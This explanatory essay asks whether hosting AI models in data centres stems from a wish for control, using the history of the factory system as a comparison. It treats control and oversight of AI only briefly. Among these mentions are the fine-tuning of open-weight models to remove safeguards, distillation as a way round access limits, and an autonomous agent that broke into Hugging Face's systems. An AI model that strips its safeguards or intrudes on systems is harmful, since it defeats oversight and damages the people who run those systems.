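# Is centralized AI deployment driven by the wish for control, and does it aid oversight?

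## The question and the terms it needs

Centralized AI deployment means running AI models in data centres and letting people use them over the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their strongest models this way. A customer sends text and receives text back, while the model stays on machines that the company owns or rents. The main alternative is to publish the model as a file, which anyone can then download, change, and run on any machine with enough memory.

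People often treat the cause and the effects of the first arrangement as a single question. The question about cause is whether AI companies keep their models in data centres because they want control over what users do, or whether running costs and the hope of revenue would have led to the same arrangement anyway. The question about effects is whether hosting makes it easier to notice misuse and correct a faulty model, and how it changes the distribution of power.

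Knowing why companies centralize deployment does not settle whether centralization aids oversight. A company that hosts its model only so it can charge for each request still handles every request, and this may one day help it catch someone planning a fraud. If managers choose hosting because they want control, they may use that control to shut out competitors and never look for misuse. Motive is weak evidence about effects, since managers who want control will probably build better tools for it. Oversight requires both observation and the power to correct, and a company can have either without the other, whatever its reasons for hosting.

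Economic historians have argued over a similar pair of questions about factories since Marx. Many European textile workers worked at home before the Industrial Revolution, but factories took over much of their trade during the nineteenth century. Historians still disagree about whether employers built factories to control workers or to cut costs, and these rival explanations can be tried out on AI.

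### The weaver and the factory hand

Under the putting-out system, a merchant supplied materials to people working at home and paid them by the piece. Clark (2003) describes the rhythm of this work in *Factory Discipline*. In a typical week, a handloom weaver took finished cloth to the merchant's warehouse on Saturday, collected payment and took home yarn for the next piece. Weavers had Saturday evening and Sunday off, and very often Monday too, a customary holiday called St. Monday. Some returned to the loom only on Wednesday. By Thursday the Saturday deadline was getting close, and on Friday a weaver might work through the night to finish a length of cloth. Weavers could stop for an afternoon to attend a wedding or a hanging because they could make up the hours later.

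The merchant sees none of this, only the cloth. He can change the price he pays, inspect the finished piece, and charge a weekly fee to anyone who keeps the work too long. In exchange he gets cheap labour and few fixed costs (those, such as machinery, that do not fall when he produces less). The weaver owns or rents the loom, so in a slack season the merchant hands out less yarn. But Langlois (1996) notes in *The Coevolution of Technology and Organization* that a worker can keep back some of the material, sell it, and hide the loss by making poorer cloth, since merchants find quantity easier to measure than quality.

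Factory discipline means an employer's direct control of hours, pace and conduct at work. Employers imposed it even on workers paid by the piece. Clark reports that 21 of 32 linen mills in Belfast in the 1890s locked out piece workers who came a few minutes late. Between 1805 and 1813, managers of one early cotton mill fined workers for talking, for sewing during working hours, and in one case for "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face". Clark finds such rules puzzling in trades where output was easy to measure and employers could have relied on that alone.

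Neither a large building nor a steam engine is enough to define a factory. In the 1840s, probably more than 30,000 English framework knitters worked in shops where they rented their machines. A machine worth 120 shillings rented for about a shilling a week. The shops were often open for 14 to 17 hours a day, and the knitters came and went as they liked. The owner lived off the rent, which didn't depend on how fast they worked, so he had little reason to supervise them.

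Langlois therefore separates the place of work from what the capitalist checks:

| | Workers concentrated | Workers dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Process supervised** | Factory system | (empty) |
| **Product checked** | Inside contracting | Putting-out system |

Inside contracting means that independent contractors work on the capitalist's premises and answer to him only for the product. The knitting shops belong in or near the same cell. The scale of cottage work helps explain why no merchant filled the cell that Langlois leaves empty. The largest merchant in early eighteenth-century Lancashire gave out work to more than 2,000 people across many small villages, and he could not have put an overseer at every loom. The master of each household supervised the work instead, keeping his family and any hired hands to their tasks. In Langlois's account, the factory moved this supervision from the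 cottage master to the factory owner.

The table is useful for AI because it shows that gathering work in one place makes supervision possible but does not guarantee it. The example of the cottage master shows why, when someone describes a system as more controllable, one also has to ask who gains control and over whom.

### One request by three routes

Suppose a lawyer wants a model to summarize a long contract. The model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and a large model has many billions of them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Running the model to produce output, such as the summary, is called inference.

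With a hosted model, the weights stay with the developer or with a cloud company under contract to it. The lawyer pastes the contract into an app, or the firm's software sends it through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs use the model. Machines in a data centre perform the inference and send back the summary. Because the text passes through the developer's system, the developer has considerable room to act. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, it can update its safety filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke a customer's access, or shut the model down entirely.

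An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. The lawyer can install a program such as Ollama, which fetches the weights and then answers requests at an address on the lawyer's own computer. Ollama accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, as Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, explain, so software written for a hosted model may need little change. The contract never leaves the office. The developer does not learn that anyone asked for a summary, and it cannot withdraw the copy, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats open-weight releases as irreversible. (Having Ollama on a laptop does not prove that the model runs there, however. The program can also forward requests to models in the cloud.)

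Running an open-weight model can take a lot of computing power and some expertise, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out, and companies now offer to do it cheaply for others. An inference host is a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines for paying users. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, follows three such start-ups, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. If the lawyer picks one of them, the contract again travels over an API to a data centre, but the company that receives it did not make the model. That company can log or refuse the request. The developer is not involved unless the lawyer chooses the developer's own service. A list of models from the research group Epoch AI has separate entries for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, as run by DeepSeek and as run by Fireworks.

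An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open source" one. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Users can run and modify such a model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

### Three things called centralization

The word "centralized" can refer to where the hardware is, who holds the weights, or who decides on permitted use. With a hosted model, one company usually accounts for all three, though a cloud firm may supply the machines, so people rarely distinguish between them. With the other two routes, the three are split between different parties.

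| | Hardware | Weights | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | Data centre of the developer or its cloud | Developer | Developer |
| **Open-weight model at an inference host** | Data centre of the host | Anyone | Host, within the licence |
| **Open-weight model on the user's machine** | The user's premises | Anyone | User, within the licence |

The middle row matters most for the causal question. An inference host may run its models in a data centre much like OpenAI's, but the weights of those models are public. Customers may also bring their own altered weights. According to Lambert, Fireworks announced in the autumn of 2026 that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customized models. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one, and providers measure and price use by the token.) Running costs may therefore explain why models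 sit in data centres, but they don't explain why some developers keep their weights private, because a model with published weights would still be cheapest to run in a data centre.

Models running on shared hardware can still be open to internal inspection by users. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research facility, runs widely used open-weight models on its own machines and lets researchers examine the models' internal states free of charge. The ordinary API of a hosted model does not give this degree of access.

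A developer can also decide what uses of a model are permitted without being able to enforce the decision. Epoch AI's list marks some downloadable models, among them Google's Gemma 4 31B, as open weights with "restricted use". Google still sets terms for such a model, but it cannot see what people do with it on their own machines. In this it resembles the putting-out merchant, except that the merchant got the finished cloth back and Google gets nothing back. A government, by contrast, could set one set of rules for every inference host in its territory. Decisions about permitted use would then be highly centralized, even if dozens of companies owned the machines and anyone could hold the weights.

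### Who uses which models in late 2026

The strongest models available to the public in late 2026 are hosted models from American companies. According to Mozilla, closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, on 1 September, and open-weight models held the next four. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag behind the closed frontier at four months, based on figures from May.

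How much people use each kind is harder to establish. The best public figures come from gateways, services that pass customers' requests on to models from many developers. One gateway is OpenRouter, whose *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of its tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025. Chinese models account for much of this. Mozilla counted seven Chinese-built open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter in August. An earlier study of the same service, *State of AI* (2026), found that Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2% of the traffic in some weeks of late 2024.

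Vercel, a second gateway, also reported a rise in the open-weight share of its tokens, from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) put the share at 56% for August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported on 19 October that the share had passed 70% for the first time.

Closed models still lead in spending, with nearly three-quarters of the money on OpenRouter. On Vercel's gateway in August, open-weight models had 56% of the tokens but only 14% of the estimated spending, so a token from a closed model cost almost eight times as much on average. Which kind of model leads in the same month's data therefore depends on whether one measures tokens or spending.

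Token shares may overstate how widely open-weight models are used. Automated agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one task, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but made only 21% of the requests, because an agent resends its instructions and earlier results at each step. OpenRouter attributes the rise of open-weight models on its platform to agents, so the open-weight share of requests, or of people, may be well below 78%.

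The gateways also cover only a small part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that OpenRouter carried just under 1% of all language-model inference. Its traffic has grown enormously since then, to 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, but Fireworks's customized models alone process more than 40 trillion a day, or more than 280 trillion a week. The gateway figures also leave out people who use a developer's own chat app or run a model on their own computer. Lambert, who collects these measurements, calls all of them "incredibly imprecise". It seems safe to conclude that developers who can switch easily between models have moved a large part of their volume to open-weight ones, but any figure for the open-weight share of the whole market would be a guess.

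The gateway figures provide little evidence about any move away from data centres, because a request through OpenRouter goes to a provider's machines whether or not the model's weights are public. The number of providers behind the service rose from 78 to 131 over the year. For this traffic, control over weights and permitted use has spread to more companies, but firms that run models for others still do the computing.

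## Why factories replaced the putting-out system

In 1760 home workers made most of Britain's cotton goods. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Factory System* (Mokyr, 2001), the country had around 900 cotton-spinning factories by 1800, though two-thirds of them were sheds and workshops with a handful of workers. By the early 1830s the average Manchester mill employed about 400 people and home spinners had disappeared. Handloom weavers prospered at home until the power loom came into use in the 1820s, but by the middle of the century they had almost disappeared as well.

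Putting-out was cheap and flexible for merchants, and workers disliked factories enough to demand higher pay to work in them. A mill owner therefore needed gains large enough to cover the building, the machinery and the extra wages. Historians disagree about what those gains were and at whose expense they came.

Karl Marx argued in 1867 that machinery let owners take more from their workers. Marglin (1974), in *The Origins and Functions of Hierarchy in Capitalist Production*, agreed that the gain came out of the workers, but he thought owners got it by controlling hours and pace, whatever machines they used. The historian David Landes replied in 1986 that machines simply made the factory cheaper. Oliver Williamson (1980) and Douglass North (1981), both economists, also thought the factory cheaper, but for them the saving lay in dealings between merchants and workers. Langlois sets the positions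 out in a grid:

| | Organization of work | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | Williamson, North | Landes |
| **Exploitation** | Marglin | Marx |

In this debate, a method is more efficient if it yields more output from the same inputs, including the workers' effort. An owner who gets a third more yarn by making his spinners work a third harder has not become more efficient, because he has also used a third more labour.

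### Discipline without new machines

Marglin divides the history into two stages. In the putting-out stage, as summarized in *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour* (Tinel, 2013), the merchant split production into small tasks and gave each worker only one. Workers had almost nobody else to sell an unfinished part to, so the merchant became indispensable without making anything himself.

Workers still decided when and how hard to work, and this became a bigger problem for merchants as trade grew. Once pay rose above a certain level, many workers chose to work less, a pattern economists call a backward-bending supply of labour. In 1769 the writer Arthur Young reported that Manchester's cotton manufacturers all believed "their best friend is high provisions", because expensive food kept people working. The factory solved the problem by leaving workers to choose only whether to work there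 at all. Since the extra output came from extra labour, Marglin concludes that factory discipline "had nothing to do with efficiency".

His best evidence comes from factories that used cottage equipment. Wool spinners used the jenny, a machine that turned many spindles at once, both at home and in factories well into the nineteenth century. Benjamin Gott, a Yorkshire wool manufacturer, used steam to prepare fibre and finish cloth, but in a 25-year career he never used it to spin or weave. He could have sent the spinning and weaving out to cottages, but he kept them on his own premises and seems to have made a satisfactory profit. Some cotton employers ran sheds with as many as 150 or 200 handlooms, and newspaper notices show that such sheds existed by the 1780s. If these looms were no better than the ones in cottages, the owners' profit must have come from something other than technique.

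Marglin also blames poor discipline, rather than engineering, for the failure of an early spinning venture. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul had a machine that spun cotton with rollers about thirty years before Richard Arkwright made his fortune with a similar one, the water frame. At a Northampton mill that used the older machine, only four of the five frames ran regularly in 1743 because too few workers turned up. The manager hung a handkerchief over each machine as a prize for the girls who did most, but the venture still failed. However, no model of the Wyatt and Paul machine survives, and historians disagree about how much better Arkwright's was.

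Unpowered factories never became the normal place for hand work, however. In 1840, according to figures Marglin gives in a note, 656 of the 3,398 handlooms in the Norwich district (19%) were in factories, as were 545 of the 1,930 in the Coventry ribbon district (28%). If supervision had been enough to make a factory profitable, most handlooms should have ended up in factories.

Economists have a more general objection, that if the boss contributed nothing, workers would have set up for themselves and kept his share. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, traces this objection to Paul Samuelson. Marglin answers that a few merchants dominated the market for half-made goods in each district, so workers had no competitive market to sell in. Berg finds this true in some places and false in others. Framework knitters in the crowded East Midlands had to accept the merchants' terms,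 but in the early Lancashire cotton trade labour was scarcer, and home workers had some bargaining power with the middlemen.

Marglin argues in places that merchants divided tasks so that no worker would know the whole trade. Tinel objects that the craftsmen did know the whole trade at the start, so ignorance cannot explain why they submitted. They lost that knowledge later, as a result of the division of labour. Tinel thinks they more likely submitted because they had no other way to live.

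### Two accounts of the machine

Landes accepted that employers wanted closer control of their workers, but he denied that this was enough to make factories succeed, because dispersed production was so cheap. He attributed the factory's success, in a phrase that Berg quotes, to "not the wish, but the muscle: the machines and the engines".

The order in which trades left the home supports him. Cotton spinning moved into mills with the water frame and the steam-driven mule, while weaving stayed in the cottage for another generation, until inventors had a working power loom. Wool combing was hard to mechanize, so domestic and small-scale producers kept it until the mid-nineteenth century, even when a factory spun the combed wool. Some work also had to move because its equipment, such as an iron-refining furnace or a large waterwheel, was too big for a home, and Mokyr notes that smaller versions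 were less efficient.

The main difficulty for Landes is that he has to treat the workshops that came before powered machinery as exceptions. Langlois points out that the factory system also outlived the central engine, remaining even after small electric motors made it possible to disperse power again.

Even the water frame may not have needed a factory. Arkwright's patent machine of 1769 was small and had a handle, and a replica in London's Science Museum spins well. A historian whom Berg quotes suspects that Arkwright feared cottagers would copy such a machine in private. His partnership granted licences only for units of a thousand spindles, a size that made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. The motive is a guess, but the licence terms suggest that the water frame became a factory machine partly because its owners wanted to control who used it.

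Marx also gave machinery the central role but drew the opposite moral. In his account, the owner pays the going wage, roughly what a worker needs to live on, and then has to get as much work as he can from the hours he has bought. In a hand trade, the length of the day and the workers' stubbornness limit how much he can get. A machine raises output per hour without any such limit, sets the pace of work, and weakens strikes by making skilled workers easier to replace. Marx thought this was possible because employers had already broken crafts down into motions simple enough for a machine to copy.

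Charles Babbage observed in 1832 that employers divide jobs so that they can buy each part of the work at its own price. In an example Berg quotes from Birmingham in the 1760s, a man stamped metal buttons for 14 to 18 pence a day while a child, who earned a penny or two, placed and removed each button. Together they stamped at least twice as many as the man could alone, and a second man would have cost far more than the child. Tinel considers Babbage's explanation a firmer basis than Marglin's for the claim that employers divided labour at the workers' expense.

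The case against Marx rests on competition. Clark counts 182 working cotton mills in the parish of Manchester in 1838, with 39,000 workers, and estimates that a cotton worker there could walk to at least 100 possible employers. An owner who paid much less than his workers' labour was worth should have lost them to a neighbour. Langlois therefore asks what stopped owners from bidding wages up. With so many mills, workers could choose between employers, so the usual radical answer, that they had no choice, holds only if they had few ways to earn a living outside the mills.

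### Stolen yarn and other transaction costs

Williamson and North argued that the putting-out system had high transaction costs, meaning the costs of making and enforcing bargains rather than of producing goods. Merchants lost material to theft, struggled to check quality, and had to coordinate many scattered workers. In a factory, the owner could watch both the yarn and the work.

Employers complained of embezzlement. In 1824 a letter to the *Blackburn Mail* claimed that it affected at least a sixth of cotton production, and urged manufacturers to move to power looms or to handloom shops, which would bring the weavers under one roof. The figure may be exaggerated, since the writer was arguing for a remedy. Bringing workers under one roof also did not stop theft by itself. Robert Owen found theft "very general" when he began at the Lanark mills in Scotland, and he had to devise a system of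 checks that would reveal losses at once.

S. R. H. Jones, an economic historian, doubts that embezzlement mattered much, because merchants expected it and set lower piece rates to cover it. Suppose a weaver usually keeps sixpence worth of yarn from each batch. A merchant who knows this can take sixpence off the piece rate, so the weaver costs him the same as an honest one on full pay. Moving the weaver into a factory to stop the theft saves nothing if the merchant has to restore the sixpence to get him there. Theft harms the merchant only when workers take more than he allowed for, or when they spoil the cloth to hide it.

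Langlois, who reports the dispute, adds that merchants opened workshops where the material was especially valuable, as with Spanish wool, or where quality was a serious problem. So they knew workshops were a remedy, but they seldom used them in the heyday of putting-out. For most goods, cheap and flexible labour was apparently worth more to them than the lost yarn.

Putting-out had also lasted for centuries with these costs, so they cannot by themselves explain why the factory came when it did. Langlois thinks how these costs changed matters more than how high they were. He follows Landes's earlier work, in which late-eighteenth-century merchants who could not get enough output from cottages indirectly lowered real piece rates, and workers made up the difference by stealing more. On this reading, the thefts were a symptom of strain in the system.

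If factories did cut theft sharply, the result was a saving according to Williamson but a cut in real wages according to Marglin, since the worker lost whatever the owner gained. Which description fits a given case depends on whether owners raised pay when the theft stopped.

### From larger markets to closer supervision

Langlois offers a fifth explanation, which draws on the others and puts them in order, starting with demand. Cloth sales grew fairly predictably in the later eighteenth century. Before the spinning machines, one handloom used the yarn of five or more spinners, so merchants who wanted more cloth ran short of yarn first. Some historians think putting-out had reached its limits by then, while others point out that it was still spreading in many trades. Langlois's explanation requires only that a different method had begun to look more profitable.

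Large and steady sales make it worth buying more durable and specialized equipment. Langlois calls this the volume effect and illustrates it with printing. A photocopier will do for a few copies of a memo, a small offset press may pay for itself if several hundred copies are needed regularly, and a serious printing press is cheaper still per copy for bigger runs. Calico printers made almost exactly this change when they replaced hand blocks with cylinders, invented in 1783. Langlois distinguishes the volume effect from the division of labour. The new cotton machines mostly repeated one spinner's motion across many bobbins and, to a lesser extent, split her job among several people.

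Better equipment raises fixed costs, although the price of any given machine tends to fall as its makers improve it. An owner with high fixed costs loses more from an idle hour. A mill hand who stops work idles a machine that costs much more than a cottage spinner's wheel, so it may be worth paying an overseer to keep the machine running.

The step from fixed costs to supervision is the weakest in the argument. An owner who can count a weaver's output can pay by the piece, charge rent for the loom, and let the weaver bear the cost of idleness. Supervision becomes necessary when individual output is hard to measure, and Langlois concedes that in textiles it usually wasn't. He therefore adds that mill hands had to learn regular hours, accuracy, and the care of machines they didn't own, and that close supervision may have been a way of teaching them. But if teaching had been the main purpose,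 employers could have relaxed once their workers were experienced, yet Belfast's linen mills were still locking out late piece workers in the 1890s.

Langlois supports this chain with examples and other historians' findings rather than measurements of his own. He has no doubt that the change was efficient, but he rejects the idea that the factory was the only or best possible outcome.

### Moving people or moving information

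Mokyr asks the slightly different question of why work left the home, and answers it by comparing two costs. Bringing workers to a factory means paying for a building and persuading people to make the journey. Evidence given to Parliament in 1831 and 1832 repeatedly mentions workers who lived an hour's walk away. Leaving workers at home means getting instructions, supervision and know-how to every cottage.

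A household could master a trade that consisted of a few rules of thumb, but after 1760 more and more processes needed mechanics, engineers or chemists as well as operatives. Much of the know-how was unwritten, so people learned it by watching others. James Watt, for example, personally supervised the building of engines at the Soho works in Birmingham. One expert in a factory could help dozens of workers, who also learned from each other, whereas a cottager had to learn of each improvement separately. According to an 1806 parliamentary report on the woollen industry, small masters could not afford the experiments that a factory owner could.

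What employers could observe also affected how they could pay. A merchant who sees only the cloth has to pay for cloth rather than hours. An employer may want to pay by the hour, perhaps because several people share one machine and nobody can tell who produced what. To do that, the employer has to bring the workers into a factory.

This account has the advantage of covering workshops without powered machinery. It also allows for a return to working at home, which cheaper communication could make possible. It is better at explaining why workers came together than how owners treated them once they had. The rented knitting shops show that experts can pass on their knowledge without anyone locking out a weaver who is five minutes late.

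### Clark's tests of coordination and coercion

Clark asks what employers gained from the lockouts and fines. Most people, he says, assume that discipline was for coordination. In a mill with many machines and a chain of tasks, one absent worker might hold up everyone else. The cotton manufacturer Ashworth, whom Marx quoted, said that a labourer who lays down his spade idles eighteen pence worth of capital, while a hand who leaves the mill idles £100,000. The other possible explanation is coercion, meaning that discipline made people work harder than they would have chosen to.

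The two theories make different predictions about effort. Owners who only wanted coordination needed workers to keep the same hours, but had no reason to raise the average amount of work. Clark infers effort from pay. In the early nineteenth century, factories paid about 17% more per unit of output than independent workers earned using the same technique, and about 60% more per week. Dividing 1.60 by 1.17 gives 1.37, so factory workers produced about 37% more each week, which Clark rounds down to a third. Derby silk weavers estimated that someone who kept factory hours would produce 48% more than the average undisciplined hard worker.

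Some of the gap may exist because many home workers also farmed. But in British experiments in the early twentieth century, the same people produced more under tighter rules, even on piece rates. Eight workers produced 7.6% more on days of enforced silence. In another trial, ten workers took turns sitting apart from the group and produced 36.4% more while isolated. Workers in both trials disliked the arrangements. The groups were tiny, but differences between factory and cottage workers cannot explain the effect.

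Clark then estimates the value of coordination by comparing two imaginary weaving mills. At Arkwright Mills, everyone works eleven hours a day, six days a week. Weavers at Freedom Mills work the same 66 hours, but the mill is open 13.2 hours a day, so they can take any one day off or start up to 2.2 hours late every morning. Freedom Mills has to pay for more overseers' time, more coal and larger stocks of half-finished goods between stages. For a typical nineteenth-century weaving mill, these extras cost about 3% of the wage bill, far too little to account for the 17% premium per unit that disciplined factories paid.

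The fines were also out of proportion to the harm. A worker five minutes late typically lost two hours' wages. Clark calculates that if a mill had stayed open an extra hour for latecomers, and only one worker in ten had used it, the fair charge for arriving an hour late would have been nine minutes' pay. The actual fines make sense as a way to change behaviour but not to recover costs.

Clark's most telling comparison is between industries. Pottery had one of the most extreme divisions of labour in Britain. A single piece could pass through 29 pairs of hands, and a 1913 survey found 87 occupations in a group of factories. Clark compares the stock held between stages with the wage bill, and by that measure loose timekeeping should have cost potteries more than cotton weavers. Yet potters came and went as they liked. In the 1840s some potteries opened for 84 hours a week to get perhaps 60 to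 63 hours of work from each person, and in 1931 a potter still said that they had no set time for starting or stopping. Pin making in Warrington was much the same. It had 14 steps, yet fewer than half the workers turned up on Mondays. Both trades used cheap hand equipment.

### Why fixed capital changes the sum

The link between capital and discipline follows from a short formula that Clark uses for the wage in a competitive market:

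w = ve − F

Here w is the weekly wage, e is the worker's effort, v is the value of each unit of effort, and F is the weekly cost of the machinery and other fixed capital that the worker ties up. Once the worker has produced enough to cover F, the value of any further output goes into the wage.

Suppose v is 1 and discipline raises effort from 10 units to 13.3, or by a third:

| | Wage at effort 10 | Wage at effort 13.3 | Rise in weekly wage | Rise in pay per unit of effort |
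|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No fixed capital (F = 0)** | 10 | 13.3 | 33% | None |
| **Costly machinery (F = 4)** | 6 | 9.3 | 55% | About 17% |

In the first row, the worker puts in a third more effort for a third more pay. That leaves nothing to make up for the fines and lost Mondays, so an owner without machines cannot attract anyone to a disciplined shop. In the second row, the same extra effort is worth much more to the worker because it spreads the cost of the machine over more output.

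The result is close to Clark's historical figures of 17% per unit and 60% per week, and the value of 4 for F is plausible. It is 43% of the factory wage in the example, and Clark puts capital costs at 35% of wages in power weaving by 1840 and higher in power spinning. In coal mining they were only 20 to 25% of wages, and much of that went on shafts and winding gear, which miners could not have used more intensively by working harder. In 1914, miners still took days off when they felt like it.

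### Whether workers hired their own discipline

Clark admits that the formula leaves a puzzle. If harder work raised the weekly wage by so much, a sensible worker should have been willing to do it without an overseer. Freedom Mills could have set the same weekly quota as Arkwright Mills, or charged a high rent for the loom and paid a high piece rate. Sheffield cutlery grinders worked on such terms for at least 40 years, paying nearly a third of their net wage for power and space, and kept their freedom. The puzzle is why this arrangement did not outcompete the disciplined mill everywhere.

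Clark argues that workers lacked self-control. Starting five minutes late makes no noticeable difference to the week's pay, and neither do the next five minutes, but by Saturday the worker has earned much less than he wanted. Clark compares him to a dieter, for whom no single bite matters. Locking out latecomers makes the loss from starting five minutes late obvious. In the abstract of his 1994 article, Clark writes that workers "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder". They disliked the rules but accepted them for the wage. Clark calls his account of their psychology speculation, and it is less well supported than his claim that discipline raised effort.

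Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan looked for the same problem in a field experiment with data entry workers. They offered a contract that penalized low output and paid nothing extra for high output. Workers who were confident they would work steadily had no financial reason to take it, but some workers chose it, and their output rose. People also worked harder as payday approached, much as the weavers had. In *workers effectively hired capitalists*, a 2014 column about the study, one of the experimenters suggests these workers might have agreed with Clark.

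The experiment makes his psychological account more believable, since it shows that some people will pay to bind themselves. It is weaker evidence about the mills, because the data entry workers could turn the contract down and keep their jobs on ordinary terms, while a cotton spinner of the 1830s could not work the same machine without accepting the lockouts.

Marglin objects to the whole idea of choice because workers had few alternatives. The 182 Manchester mills gave them a choice of employers, but he argues that the relevant alternative was work that left them some control, even for lower pay, which nobody who organized production had a reason to offer. Where such work existed, people stayed in it despite miserable earnings. About 250,000 domestic cotton weavers survived well into the nineteenth century, and new entrants kept joining them. He also reports that handloom weavers earned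 more in factories than at home for the same work, so he and Clark agree that factories paid a premium but disagree about whether accepting it shows consent.

Mokyr explains how people could freely choose factory work and still end up worse off. Factories lowered the price of cloth, which reduced what cottage weavers could earn, until mill work became the better of two bad options. Clark's 60% premium compares factory pay with the pay of independent workers. Factories were pushing down those workers' earnings, so part of the premium may reflect that decline rather than attractive factory pay.

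Many of the earliest factory workers did not choose to work there. Mokyr describes recruiting agents who took children from workhouses, and in 1796 the mill owner Samuel Oldknow acquired seventy children from the London parish of Clerkenwell. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, finds that early cotton factories employed mostly children because adults without factory experience were relatively unproductive there. The share of children fell as a market for experienced adult workers developed, before effective laws against child labour arrived in the early 1830s. Clark's account is therefore more plausible for these later adult workers than for the first mill workers.

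### How control and technology worked together

Henry Houldsworth's businesses show both causes. In 1795 he ran a hand-spinning factory in Manchester, where spinners on piece rates worked irregular hours through the week, as handloom weavers did. By 1816 he owned powered cotton mills in Scotland and enforced a strict 75-hour week there, but he let the women who picked cotton by hand come and go as they wished. In evidence that Clark quotes, he explained that steady work always mattered, but less for a hand-spinner, who used much less capital.

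Houldsworth wanted steady workers in both 1795 and 1816, but the price of the machines had changed. Mokyr therefore thinks Clark's theory ultimately comes down to technology, because if new machinery raised fixed costs, it was also what made discipline profitable. That goes a little too far, because Sheffield's grinders used powered equipment for decades without factory discipline. Machinery made extra effort more valuable, but owners still had to find a way to get it from workers.

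The wish for control also influenced the technology. If Arkwright's partners licensed the water frame only in large units to protect their patent, that wish helped determine what kind of machine spinners would use, and the machine in turn made supervision more profitable.

Control and technology are hard to separate as explanations for the factory, because controlling workers saved owners the most money where fixed capital was large. An owner who cared only about cost and one who enjoyed giving orders would both have imposed strict discipline in a power-spinning mill. Only the second would have imposed it on the women who picked cotton by hand, since it would have saved little money there.

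## What controllability means for AI, and where the factory comparison fails

In a cotton mill it was obvious who controlled whom, but people often call an AI system "controllable" without saying who controls it. The standards bodies ISO and IEC deliberately leave this open. Their *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property that allows a "controller" to intervene in a system, and the controller can be any authorized person or other outside agent. The system has to show the controller its state and carry out the controller's instructions.

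A model can meet both conditions for one party and neither for another. Someone who runs a model on a laptop without an internet connection can read everything it produces and stop it by closing the program, while the company that trained it can do neither. Controllability is therefore the ability of a particular party to observe, restrict, change or stop a model's use or behaviour. ISO/IEC describe it as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so a controller may have the ability to intervene but never use it.

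### Four relations of control

Hosting a model gives its developer control over users, which the developer loses by publishing the weights. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned (further trained on new examples) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

A developer's control over the model itself is a separate matter, and Anthropic seeks it partly through training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and they ask Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. They admit that training may not produce this behaviour. Hosting gives the company a second safeguard, because it can stop running the model even if the training failed, as long as no copy has left its machines. Askell and Carlsmith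 also write that people who steal the weights gain no legitimate authority over Claude, but thieves could try to train Claude to accept their authority.

Governments can in turn control developers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026). A developer that can't tell which users are foreign has to cut off all of them. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after talks with the government (Bove, 2026). The government only had to give an order to one company. A similar order against a published model could have stopped official downloads, but people would have kept the copies they already had.

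For Anthropic's customers, the same episode showed how little control they had over a model they depended on. Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models, had a different problem in July 2026, after an autonomous agent broke into part of its systems. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions with hosted models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers made the models refuse, because the records contained real attack commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the staff then did the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Hugging Face recommended keeping a vetted self-hosted model as a fallback, but did not ask developers to drop the safeguards.

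A government may like hosted models when it regulates AI but not when it uses AI itself. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on isolated classified networks without negotiating a usage policy. People who run models locally still need somewhere to get the model files and the software to load them, and *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) finds that Hugging Face is becoming hard to avoid for both. Unlike a hosted model, though, a working local copy remains usable if its supplier closes.

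### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for hosting models as a safety measure. The developer lets people use a model, within limits, without giving them a file they could copy.

One aim is to prevent harmful use. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis tool. Vetting works best on a hosted service, where the developer can check whether customers follow the rules and change the rules later. OpenAI's early rules for its GPT-3 models allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and left social media posts to case-by-case review.

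The other aim is to stop users from getting around these limits by altering or copying the model. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer tried to prevent. Users without the weights can still try distillation, which means training a new model on the hosted model's outputs, so a developer may limit how many requests they make.

Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same result by publishing only part of a system. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by releasing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users got nothing usable unless they could replace that code, and those who found a substitute online got the whole chatbot.

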